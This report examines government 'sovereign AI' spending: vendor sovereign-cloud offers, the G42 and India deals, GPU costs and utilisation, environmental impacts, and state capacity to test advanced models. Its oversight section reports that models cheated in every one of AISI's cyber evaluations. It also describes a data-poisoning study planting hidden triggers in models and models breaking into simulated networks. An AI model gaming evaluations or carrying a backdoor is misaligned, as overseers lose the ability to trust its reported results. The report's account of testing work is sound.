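Many governments try to avoid depending on foreign suppliers by buying products sold as "sovereign". Meinhardt and colleagues examined the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, using public information up to June 2026. They found that the products give customers more control over where data is stored and who runs the machines, but often change the form of their dependence on the seller without ending it.

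The CLOUD Act and American export controls both matter here, and a product that protects a customer from one may not protect it from the other. The CLOUD Act applies to companies that possess or control data, so exposure depends on who owns and runs the service. Export controls apply to the technology, so American chips and software remain subject to them no matter who runs them. The table compares the products on both, and its last column is an inference from how each product works.

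| Product | Who runs it | Can American authorities demand the data? | If Washington cuts off the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American cloud with added controls | The American company | Yes, but they may be unable to read it if the customer holds the keys | Service probably stops |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Staff living in the EU, employed by AWS subsidiaries | Probably, since AWS owns it | May run for a time without its parent |
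| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS or Bleu in France | A French company using Google or Microsoft technology | Much harder | Keeps running, without new updates |
| Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff | Very hard | Keeps running, without new updates |
| Nvidia "AI factory" | Usually a local telecoms company | Hard, since Nvidia does not hold the data | Keeps running, without new chips |
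| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI, sometimes in a local data centre | Yes, for data that OpenAI holds | Loses the model |

Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that American law still applies. Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored files well but help less with AI, because a model has to process documents in readable form. Cloud companies try to narrow this gap with "confidential computing", which processes the data inside a sealed part of the chip.

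The French arrangements offer stronger legal protection than the AWS cloud in Germany, which is separate from the company's other systems but still owned by AWS. Thales, a French defence company, owns most of S3NS, which runs on Google's technology. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Both aim to meet SecNumCloud, France's strictest standard for cloud security, which limits how much of a provider non-European investors may own.

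Disconnected clouds provide the most operational control. They suit defence and intelligence work, and British intelligence agencies use one that AWS built. But they cost more and are harder to run, and Meinhardt and colleagues question whether some of them are fully isolated.

Nvidia sells AI infrastructure that the buyer owns, while OpenAI sells access to strong models. Nvidia's AI factory is a complete package of chips, networking and software that a telecoms company can have running in as little as 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with one, and put sovereign AI at about $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The buyer gets real control over data and operations, but buying everything as one package makes it harder to replace any one part. OpenAI argues that most countries could not develop their own strong models. Of its 18 country programmes, about half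 involve the Stargate data-centre project and six cover only education. None of the 18 lets the government inspect or change the underlying model.

Smaller sellers have similar limits. OVHcloud, which will provide the cloud for the European Central Bank's digital euro, is French, so it gives European customers better legal protection than an American provider. But companies like it usually rely on the same American chips.

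The review is better evidence of what these products contain than of how they affect the governments that buy them. It covers only the best-known offers and does not measure what it would cost a customer to leave. Its warning that complete packages deepen lock-in is plausible, but a country that previously rented everything from an American cloud may still be less dependent on foreign suppliers after buying such a package.

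### G42 changes sides

The Emirati company G42, chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, has gone further than most in choosing which foreign suppliers to depend on. It at first worked with both American and Chinese suppliers. That became impossible in 2023, Joshi writes, when the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the Emirates because of the country's ties to Chinese technology firms. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware.

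G42's rewards came in stages. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in the company (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, almost nine times the number in Abu Dhabi's government cloud. Approval depended on meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Bureau of Industry and Security was to monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

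The department did not specify those requirements in its announcement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing them as part of a clear plan for chip exports to the Gulf. Until Washington does, other governments cannot tell what a similar deal would require of them.

The later terms are public and harsher, since G42 may have to stop being an Emirati company to keep its easy access to chips beyond April 2027. Joshi concludes that changing suppliers replaced the UAE's reliance on Beijing with a deeper reliance on Washington and pushed it to align its security standards with America's. The UAE also lost much of its ability to play the two powers against each other, although it kept several Chinese partnerships.

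### India's Emirati supercomputer

G42 is now a supplier itself. In January 2026 Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the UAE's president announced a supercomputer for India that G42 would supply jointly with Cerebras, an American chipmaker. The Abu Dhabi Media Office promised in *G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner* (2026) that the machine would be located in India, operate under "India-defined governance frameworks" and keep all its data in the country. Start-ups, universities and ministries would be able to use it.

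G42 says the planned machine will have 64 Cerebras systems with a combined peak of 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion calculations a second. That is about the same peak as 8,000 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. India's public programme had 38,000 GPUs of various kinds in early 2026, all from American firms, so the new machine would add usefully to the country's capacity but not transform it.

India would have different degrees of control over different parts of the project:

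- **Data.** Indian law would govern it.
- **Operation.** G42 would install, run and maintain the system with C-DAC, an Indian government computing centre.
- **Money.** Joshi reports that the funding is Emirati. She also writes that G42 plans a network of facilities that it builds, owns and operates for governments, with India the first to join.
- **Chips.** They are American and remain subject to American export rules.

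The agreement is also less final than some accounts suggest. The two sides finalised a "term sheet", a summary of the main terms that normally comes before a full contract, in February, according to *Visit of the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi* (PMIndia, 2026), from the Indian prime minister's office. The document they exchanged in May was still a term sheet, according to *UAE President and Indian Prime Minister witness exchange* (2026), on the UAE President's website. G42's announcement that month gives no price or start date.

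India gains a second chip design, a new source of money and a partner other than the United States or China. Joshi calls this approach "managed interdependence", in which a country builds capacity in some areas and forms partnerships to reduce its exposure in others. In exchange, India takes on an Emirati operator whose own access to chips depends on Washington. The second chip design may also be less separate from Nvidia's than it looked. Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership on 1 December and plan new joint technology for 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Cerebras stock jumps 20% after Nvidia partnership to speed up AI inference* (2026). The deal would increase India's independence most if C-DAC's engineers learned to run the system alone and India had the right to buy it. Neither appears in the public announcements.

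### Can dependence be a source of strength?

Defenders of such deals argue that total independence was never possible and that a country can choose its dependencies well. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, judges sovereignty by whether a state can still switch providers, impose conditions and adapt the technology. By this standard, a country with several foreign suppliers and open technical standards may be more sovereign than one with a single "national" cloud. Belli argues that having varied suppliers also makes it harder for any foreign power to use that dependence to apply political pressure.

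Using several suppliers helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose a ministry has a 5 percent chance each year of losing any one supplier. If it has two whose risks are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If both are American and half of each one's risk comes from a US government order that would stop both, the chance is about 2.6 percent, roughly ten times as high. The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning explains why using both Microsoft and Amazon protects a ministry much better against a price rise or a technical failure than against such an order. An open-weight model on the ministry's own machines would protect it against all three.

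Some evidence supports the bargaining argument. The UAE has spent a reported $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, and Joshi argues that hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms has increased its leverage. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs data centres in the Gulf to stay ahead of China in computing power. Washington also wants to sell AI abroad, and in April 2026 the Commerce Department invited American companies to compete for federal help in exporting complete AI packages. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the programme may succeed only if it meets buyers' demands for sovereignty. A government can use these American interests to negotiate better terms, but it loses much of its leverage if it accepts the whole package and can no longer credibly threaten to leave.

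G42's 2027 deadline shows how far this leverage extends, even over a rich and willing partner. Kazakhstan, which has much less to offer, faced long delays in getting Nvidia chips for its first supercomputer because of American export controls. Belli proposes that countries in this position buy together and share infrastructure, but he concedes that such cooperation is hard to sustain when the partners' interests and abilities differ.

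## What else could the money buy?

Joint purchasing would let smaller countries share the cost of AI computing, but they would still be spending money that could go to something else. The opportunity cost of a programme is the value of the best alternative that a government gives up to pay for it. A useful cluster is still a poor purchase if the same money would have achieved more in hospitals, schools or a cheaper form of AI. For computing hardware, the opportunity cost depends heavily on how much the machines are used, because a government pays for a GPU even when it is idle.

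### The price of a useful hour

Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 billion to $5 billion. Suppose a government pays $4 billion, or $40,000 per GPU, and writes the machines off over five years, which is 43,800 hours. If u is utilisation, the share of those hours in which a GPU does useful work, then

capital cost per useful hour = price per GPU ÷ (43,800 × u).

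If the cluster is always busy, each GPU-hour costs about $0.91. At 40 percent use it costs about $2.28.

Governments now seem to pay far more than $40,000 per GPU. In June 2026 South Korea's science ministry chose three cloud companies to install and run 9,704 of Nvidia's newest GPUs under a programme worth 2.08 trillion won (김, *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행* (2026)). That is about 214 million won per GPU, or $145,000 at 1,475 won to the dollar. The head of India's AI mission has said that 1,000 GPUs cost 5 billion to 8 billion rupees (*India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100000* (2026)), or $56,000 to $89,000 each at 90 rupees to the dollar.

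| Price basis | Price per GPU | Always busy | 75% use | 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward and Rogoyski, midpoint | $40,000 | $0.91 | $1.22 | $2.28 |
| India, low estimate | $56,000 | $1.27 | $1.69 | $3.17 |
| India, high estimate | $89,000 | $2.03 | $2.71 | $5.07 |
| South Korea | $145,000 | $3.31 | $4.41 | $8.28 |

The Korean figure overstates the price of the chips because it includes installing and operating them. These GPUs are also much faster than older ones, so the ministry counts the order as equal to about 19,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which lowers the price to about $74,000 per B200. But the three companies will keep 3,328 of the GPUs for their own business, presumably as part of their payment, so the public gets fewer than the full order.

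Electricity matters much less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the 100,000-GPU cluster would draw 130 to 180 megawatts, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that adds 13 to 18 cents to the cost of each GPU-hour. European industrial users pay roughly twice the American price, but that difference adds less to the cost than a fall in utilisation from 75 to 60 percent.

The calculation also shows when renting is cheaper. If a cloud company charges $2.50 an hour for a comparable GPU, and an owner's running costs are 50 cents an hour, buying at $40,000 saves money only if the GPU is busy more than 46 percent of the time. Renting within the country can still protect sensitive data. 최 (2026) reports in *정부, 민간 AIDC서 GPU서비스 직접 조달…공공 클라우드 개방 가속* that a Korean government data centre in Daegu will use GPUs at a Samsung SDS site over a dedicated line. This is the first time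 the government has taken GPU services directly from a private AI data centre, after years of keeping its systems closed for security reasons.

### How busy are public machines?

Few governments publish utilisation figures, but the lawmaker Kim Woo-young obtained the records of a South Korean programme that rents GPUs from cloud companies for firms and researchers. Of the 620 GPUs it assigned in 2025, 443 ran at below 50 percent utilisation and only 36 at 80 percent or more, according to 남 and 한 (2026), in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*. In 2026, 350 of 478 ran at below 50 percent and 44 at 80 percent or more.

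The government's own GPUs do little better. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that 51.8 percent of 10,104 allocated GPUs were in use in September 2026. About 4,900 were idle, half as many as the government had ordered in June. A ministry official told 남 and 한 that the government had practically no GPUs left over. These claims can both be true, because a GPU reserved by one laboratory is unavailable to others even when it is idle.

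These figures are hard to interpret because the ministry did not explain how it calculates utilisation, and it pointed out that projects need GPUs at different times. But it also plans to spend 3.85 trillion won on computing in 2027, up from 2.08 trillion. *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry will deploy another 16,832 GPUs that year. It will also take back underused GPUs for other projects, which is cheaper than buying new ones.

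Some of the idle time probably comes from a lack of people who can run large jobs. In a 2023 survey of 2,354 Korean AI companies, respondents rated the shortage of AI staff as a bigger obstacle (4.25 out of 5) than the shortage of computing (3.62). The survey is old, but it suggests that some of the next billion won should be spent on engineers.

India has a similar problem, though its programme is designed differently. The Press Information Bureau says the country's AI mission offers more than 38,000 GPUs at 65 rupees an hour. At the mission chief's prices, the capital cost of a GPU in constant use is 114 to 183 rupees an hour, so users pay between a third and a little over half of it. Even so, Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March that only a fifth of the GPUs on the mission's portal were in use. It attributed this to slow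 allocation, long deployment times and customers' lack of money. Private companies own these GPUs, so they, rather than the state, probably bear much of the cost when the GPUs sit idle.

British researchers have kept their public machines busier. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. They had enough capacity for their users at first, including 414 projects from 43 universities, but demand now appears to be reaching the limit. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users who get free computing time are likely to ask for a lot of it and speak well of it, so these findings are better evidence that people use the machines than that the machines are worth their cost.

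A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1. The government has estimated the long-run return on public research spending in general at £8 for every £1. The two estimates may count benefits differently, but the return on AI computing is not obviously better than what ordinary research grants could have earned.

A third British report, by the consultancy Technopolis, forecasts that national demand for AI computing will grow about thirtyfold, from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure looks far too high. It equals about four million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs running continuously, while Isambard-AI, the larger of the two public machines, has about 5,400 GPUs. Technopolis also says that national programmes meet about 15 percent of the demand, which would take more than half a million GPUs. A treasury should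 check the units before using this forecast to decide how much computing to buy.

Idle GPUs are common in business too. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* reports a survey by the American outlet VentureBeat of 385 respondents from organisations with at least 100 staff. Of these, 79 percent said their GPUs sat idle at least half the time. Some companies deliberately keep spare capacity for busy periods. Governments are therefore not unusually wasteful, but unlike companies they are wasting public money.

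Taxpayers take on the same risk when a state guarantees a private data centre's loans. The guarantee costs nothing while the data centre has enough customers but becomes expensive when they leave. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. If AI demand falls sharply, many borrowers could fail together, and a government that has guaranteed several data centres would have to pay for all of them while its tax revenue was also falling.

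### Electricity, water and neighbours

A government can have the money for a cluster and still be unable to switch it on. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) use a financial model of data centres that they built with a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They found that the time needed to get a site running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. Losing typical state tax incentives costs about 60 percent as much as the delay. Germany comes last in their country ranking because it has the longest waits.

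The model measures profits for private developers, not benefits to the public, but the result is useful to a finance ministry because faster permits and grid connections may attract more data centres than a subsidy would, for less public money. Grid delays also raise costs for a state that buys its own machines. If the $4 billion cluster arrives a year before its grid connection, the government has four years to use it instead of five, and the cost per GPU-hour rises from $0.91 to $1.14, assuming the GPUs are always busy.

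*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates what a small cluster of 1,024 GPUs would use in a year in four countries of the Global South. It assumes the cluster is cooled by evaporating water and housed in the kind of inefficient building common in hot climates.

| Country | Water (million litres) | CO₂ (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
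| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

The differences in emissions come almost entirely from the electricity supply. Bangladesh generates nearly all its power from fossil fuels, while about 90 percent of Kenya's comes from clean sources. The same cluster in Sweden would emit 412 tonnes. A government that wants its own model could therefore train it abroad on clean power and run it at home, where the confidential documents are. This would cut training emissions by about 97 percent compared with training in India, although the government would have to trust a foreign host during training.

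These figures come from a model that uses national averages, not from measurements at real sites. The researchers also assume every server draws peak power all year, so the estimates are probably too high for machines as lightly used as South Korea's.

The cluster in the Emirates would use only about as much water as 190 residents, who each use more than 500 litres a day. If the operators of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi used evaporative cooling at the same rate, it would take roughly 110 billion litres a year, as much as 600,000 residents, in a country that gets 42 percent of its drinking water by removing salt from seawater. They could avoid most of this with immersion cooling, which puts the servers in a bath of non-conducting liquid. It cuts the estimate for the small cluster by 98 percent.

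Bangladesh has a harder problem because more than a fifth of its land floods in an average year and its grid is unreliable. Its draft AI policy calls for buying GPUs centrally for all government agencies but does not say where to put them or how to power them.

In poorer countries, the electricity also has an opportunity cost. The study cites a $300 million American investment in African data centres that created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs, on a continent where 600 million people have no electricity. Cutting the investment would not by itself have connected any homes, since that also takes power lines and customers who can pay. But where a grid already rations power, a data centre with a guaranteed supply leaves less for everyone else.

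Local opposition can stop a data centre that has both funding and electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an American survey from August 2026 in which opposition to nearby data centres had risen by 12 points in four months, with increases among supporters of both parties. Subsidies increase opposition if residents see that they are paying for a building that raises their bills and employs few of them.

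### Cheaper kinds of control

Woodward and Rogoyski list four forms of sovereignty that a country without frontier AI can afford, shown in the first four rows below. They give the costs as orders of magnitude, so a real project could easily cost three times as much or a third as much. The last two rows are options they also recommend but do not price.

| Option | Indicative cost | What it protects against | Main weakness |
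|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference on open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A cut-off by a foreign supplier | Falls behind if developers stop releasing good weights |
| Legal control over data | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data | Provides no computing |
| Models adapted to national languages | Single-digit millions of dollars each | Neglect by commercial developers | Relies on someone else's base model |
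| Skilled staff and independent testing | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or run AI | Trained people can emigrate |
| Access guarantees by treaty | Concessions more than cash | Sudden or arbitrary restrictions | The other side can break them |
| Pooled regional computing | A share of a joint machine | High costs and low use | The host may put its own users first |

Suppose a government spends $200 million on inference, $50 million on ten adapted models, and $50 million a year for five years on staff and testing. The total is $500 million, an eighth of the price of the 100,000-GPU cluster. Only the cluster could train a large model, but few governments have a team able to do that. Ministries that want secure translation, document search and a fallback during a cut-off would get most of what they need from the cheaper package.

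Training a mid-sized model from scratch falls between the two. *The Environmental Cost* reports that India's Sarvam trained its models on 4,096 GPUs for about $30 million and estimates that a run of this kind uses about 3,760 megawatt-hours of electricity. Adapting an existing model on eight GPUs for a week would use 1.7 megawatt-hours. The extra electricity is affordable, but a government should have a reason for training from scratch, such as giving its engineers experience.

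Skills and adoption have no single price, because retraining nurses and replacing a tax office's software are different jobs. Written off over five years, the cluster costs $800 million a year, and at 40 percent use, $480 million of that pays for idle capacity. At an assumed $2,000 a course, the $480 million would train 240,000 people every year. Many would learn little, and the country would still have to pay for software, but the courses could reach firms that will never train a model. Song and colleagues also advise governments to add up the demand for AI across their ministries and industries, since suppliers compete harder for a large customer. This costs almost nothing compared with a data centre.

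Access guarantees cost little money, but the other government will want something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries use their strengths elsewhere in the supply chain, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, to obtain enforceable promises of continued access and rights to buy replacements. Few countries have anything as valuable as those machines to trade.

### Sharing a machine

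Pooling can raise utilisation because different countries need computing at different times. Suppose that each of four countries needs 1,000 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 500, and that each wants enough to cover two standard deviations above its average. These numbers are invented. Alone, each must buy 1,000 + 2 × 500 = 2,000 GPUs, and uses half of them on average. If their needs vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 500 × √4 = 1,000, so together they need only

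4,000 + 2 × 1,000 = 6,000 GPUs,

instead of 8,000, and average use rises to 67 percent. The gain shrinks if everyone is busy at once, for example before the same conference deadline, and disappears if all four need the machine in the same crisis.

Europe's EuroHPC partnership shows that states can share supercomputers. They still care a lot about location, though, and a member state's pledge to the planned gigafactories lapses if none of them is built on its territory. The African Union's strategy favours regional infrastructure over 55 separate national systems. Sharing is most useful there, since the continent has only about 15,000 GPUs and many countries would struggle to keep even a small national cluster busy.

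Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose pooling on a much larger scale. They argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition should combine its members' sites, electricity, capital and supply chains to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. A coalition that includes the United States would do little for a government worried about another order like that of June 2026, unless it came with guarantees that Washington could not revoke by letter. A coalition of middle powers would offer more protection from Washington but would have less money and no leading chip designer.

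### Dividing a budget

A government that wants several of these things still has to decide how much to spend on each. Singh and Sengupta recommend dividing the money so that the last dollar spent on each pillar adds the same amount to their sovereignty score.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A government has $1 billion for compute and data and gives them equal weight. If x is the amount for compute in hundreds of millions of dollars, the compute score is 1 − e^(−0.2x) and the data score is 1 − e^(−0.5(10 − x)), so data money works faster. The last dollar adds the same to both when

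0.5 × 0.2 × e^(−0.2x) = 0.5 × 0.5 × e^(−0.5(10 − x)),

which gives x ≈ 5.83. The government should spend about $583 million on compute and $417 million on data, for a total score of 0.78. If it spent everything on compute, it would score only 0.43.

The answer depends on weights that the government chooses. If it gives compute 80 percent of the weight and data 20 percent, the best compute budget rises to $781 million, even though only the weights have changed. Singh and Sengupta suggest that ministries, academics and civil society score the priorities openly. That would make the weights easier to challenge, but they would still be political choices, and a ministry that had already decided to buy GPUs could choose weights to justify the purchase.

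The model partly accounts for opportunity cost. Raising a rupee in tax costs the economy more than a rupee, because taxes discourage work and investment. For India, Singh and Sengupta use a 1987 estimate that puts this cost at 1.54 to 2.17 rupees. They divide it by the weight the government gives to sovereignty over openness, which they set at 0.7, and conclude that a programme should return at least 2.2 to 3.1 rupees for each rupee spent.

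But the return is in points on a sovereignty scale and the cost is in money, so officials cannot compare the two until they put a price on a point. In the example above, the last $100 million adds about 0.03 to the score. That clears the Indian threshold only if the government values going from no sovereignty to complete sovereignty at $7 billion to $10 billion. Officials who use the model should have to state that figure.

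Another weakness is that a country's score depends only on its own spending. A cluster in the model keeps its value forever, whereas a real one falls behind each year as rivals buy newer machines. If ten neighbouring states all follow the rule and buy GPUs together, they may bid up the price. A state that hopes to attract start-ups or sell AI abroad has to take these effects into account, but one that wants computing for hospital records can largely ignore them, because its neighbours' purchases do not make its own machines worse at reading X-rays.

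Singh and Sengupta's practical targets are more useful than the score. They suggest that India match spending on language data with booked GPU time, keep utilisation of public GPUs above 75 percent, and tie at least 40 percent of booked hours to Indian-language datasets. An auditor could check all three. Most of South Korea's rented GPUs would miss the utilisation target.

### Paying for room to grow

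Defenders of large purchases can reply that today's utilisation is the wrong test, because a country that owns some capacity and has people who can run it can expand quickly if AI becomes much more important or a supplier cuts it off. Economists call this option value, meaning the worth of being able to act later, even if the chance never comes. Britain's experience gives the argument some support, since its public machines went from having enough capacity to seeming short of it early in their operation.

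The cost of idle GPUs is then like an insurance premium, and a government can ask whether it is paying too much. At 40 percent use, the idle part of the $4 billion cluster costs $480 million a year. If the chance of an emergency that needs it is 5 percent a year, an invented figure, the spare capacity has to prevent a loss of $9.6 billion to be worth keeping. At the same utilisation, the idle part of a $100 million inference centre costs $12 million a year and has to prevent a loss of only $240 million. A national hospital network could plausibly lose that much if its AI systems failed for long, but few governments could name a $9.6 billion loss that 60,000 spare GPUs would prevent.

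GPUs are also a poor way to keep an option open, because they become outdated quickly. In November 2025 Isambard-AI was the 11th most powerful supercomputer in the world and Dawn was 92nd. A year later they were 15th and 117th, Salmon reports. Land, a grid connection and an experienced team last much longer. They are also harder to get quickly, if Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are right that the wait for power is what holds projects back.

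South Korea has kept some of this flexibility in its planned national AI computing centre. *국가AI컴퓨팅센터 GPU, B200 확정 아냐…최신 AI 반도체 도입* (한, 2026) reports that the government will not commit to the B200 chips named in the original proposal and will instead buy the most advanced chips available at the time. A government could go further by preparing a site with power and cooling but filling only part of it until users need more.

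If a country delays buying chips, they may not be for sale when it wants them. American export rules can change within days, and Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first GPUs. A country that doubts its future access has a reason to buy enough machines early to run its essential services through a long embargo.

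## Does the spending help states oversee advanced AI?

A government that buys GPUs in case of an embargo could also use them to examine models built by others, and engineers who can run a large cluster have skills that a regulator needs. Belli defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate" AI systems. Because most sovereign AI projects pay for development, any gain in understanding or regulating AI is usually a by-product.

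Few governments have made overseeing advanced AI a goal of this spending. According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a paper from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that summarizes a June 2026 expert workshop, sovereignty debates in middle powers and emerging economies are mostly about dependence on foreign firms. They rarely cover dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or rogue AI agents. When Washington cut off Fable 5, foreign politicians worried more about the American "kill switch" than about the abilities that had alarmed American officials.

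### What oversight takes

Oversight of advanced AI consists of several jobs that need different things.

| Task | What it needs | What sovereign AI spending supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Specialist staff, early access to the model with its safeguards off, some compute | Compute and perhaps staff, but no access |
| Inspecting weights and internals | The weights, researchers, from dozens to thousands of GPUs | Compute, and practice on open or national models |
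| Monitoring large training runs | A legal duty to report, or control over the sites where the runs take place | Little, unless frontier companies train in the country |
| Enforcing rules on developers | A law, lawyers, and a market that developers want | Almost nothing |
| Responding to incidents | A duty to report, staff on call, access to logs | Logs and practice at domestic sites |
| Checking AI used inside government | A register of systems, contract terms, auditors | A good deal, if ministries run the models themselves |

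The strongest case that the spending helps oversight is for compute, because testers with too little of it will underestimate a model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, found in 2026 that agents solved harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. The number of attempts matters too. If a model breaks into a test network in 10 percent of attempts, a test of ten attempts has a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of showing no successes. The tester needs 44 attempts to bring that chance below 1 percent.

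Answering some safety questions also requires a team that can train a model. In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on clean and poisoned text. They found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of every size they tested. A national model team could run similar experiments, since its own models are often at least that large.

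A state has some legal power over a data centre on its own soil. It can send inspectors, require the operator to report its largest customers and, in an emergency, have the machines switched off. Ministers also say that investment gives a country influence over the companies. According to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the British technology secretary called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal", and cited both AISI and the Sovereign AI fund as examples of the government working in new ways.

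### What Britain's testers needed

Britain is a good place to check these claims because it has an experienced testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and no frontier developer of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.) AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate path for the attacker to find. Specialists reviewed the security design of this one and planted no such path, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model broke through in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test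 in five hours*, and Britain's cybersecurity centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show that Astra could break into a well-defended company.

The median run cost $168, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. The scarce inputs were people who could build a realistic network and OpenAI's cooperation. Testers needed that cooperation because an outsider cannot simply switch off a closed model's safeguards. The model also ran on OpenAI's side, so a British supercomputer was of little use for this test.

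Compute matters more for open-weight models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders a public warning four days before the weights were due. The testers used the simulated network, which K3 beat in one of ten attempts, and ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24 percent scored by GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

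According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Owning compute would have helped here, because a state with the weights and enough GPUs can run whatever tests it wants. The state would need few GPUs, since K3's minimum of 64 chips is about 1 percent of the number in Britain's Isambard-AI, although the chips differ. The ten attempts on the simulated network used at most a billion tokens in total, while SK Telecom processed ten thousand times as many to train A.X K1.

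The British government promised AISI priority access to public supercomputers when it set the institute up, which is probably the clearest case of public compute serving oversight. Even with a generous allowance for repeated attempts and research on models' internals, this oversight work would need hundreds or a few thousand GPUs. That could justify part of Isambard-AI, but not a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

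People who can evaluate advanced AI are harder to find than GPUs. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to read what an agent did before trusting its score. Still, a small group can start testing models. By February 2024, AISI had recruited 23 researchers and leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and had started testing models before their release.

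### Seventeen days without early access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and reports that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model. American officials wanted to secure their own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

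AISI could do little about it, because the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need legislation to get one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Washington then reversed its position. On 11 October, 17 days after the Politico report, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

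The episode is evidence against the idea that national investment gives a country influence over developers. Britain had already promised up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI fund when the White House made the request. The timing also counts against the idea, since AISI was testing unreleased models in early 2024, well over a year before the government announced that money. American officials gave no public reason for the reversal, so British investment may still have played some part in it.

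AISI seems to have gained access to models mainly by being useful to their developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, which gives developers free expert testing. But developers no longer decide alone who gets access to their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which firms could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

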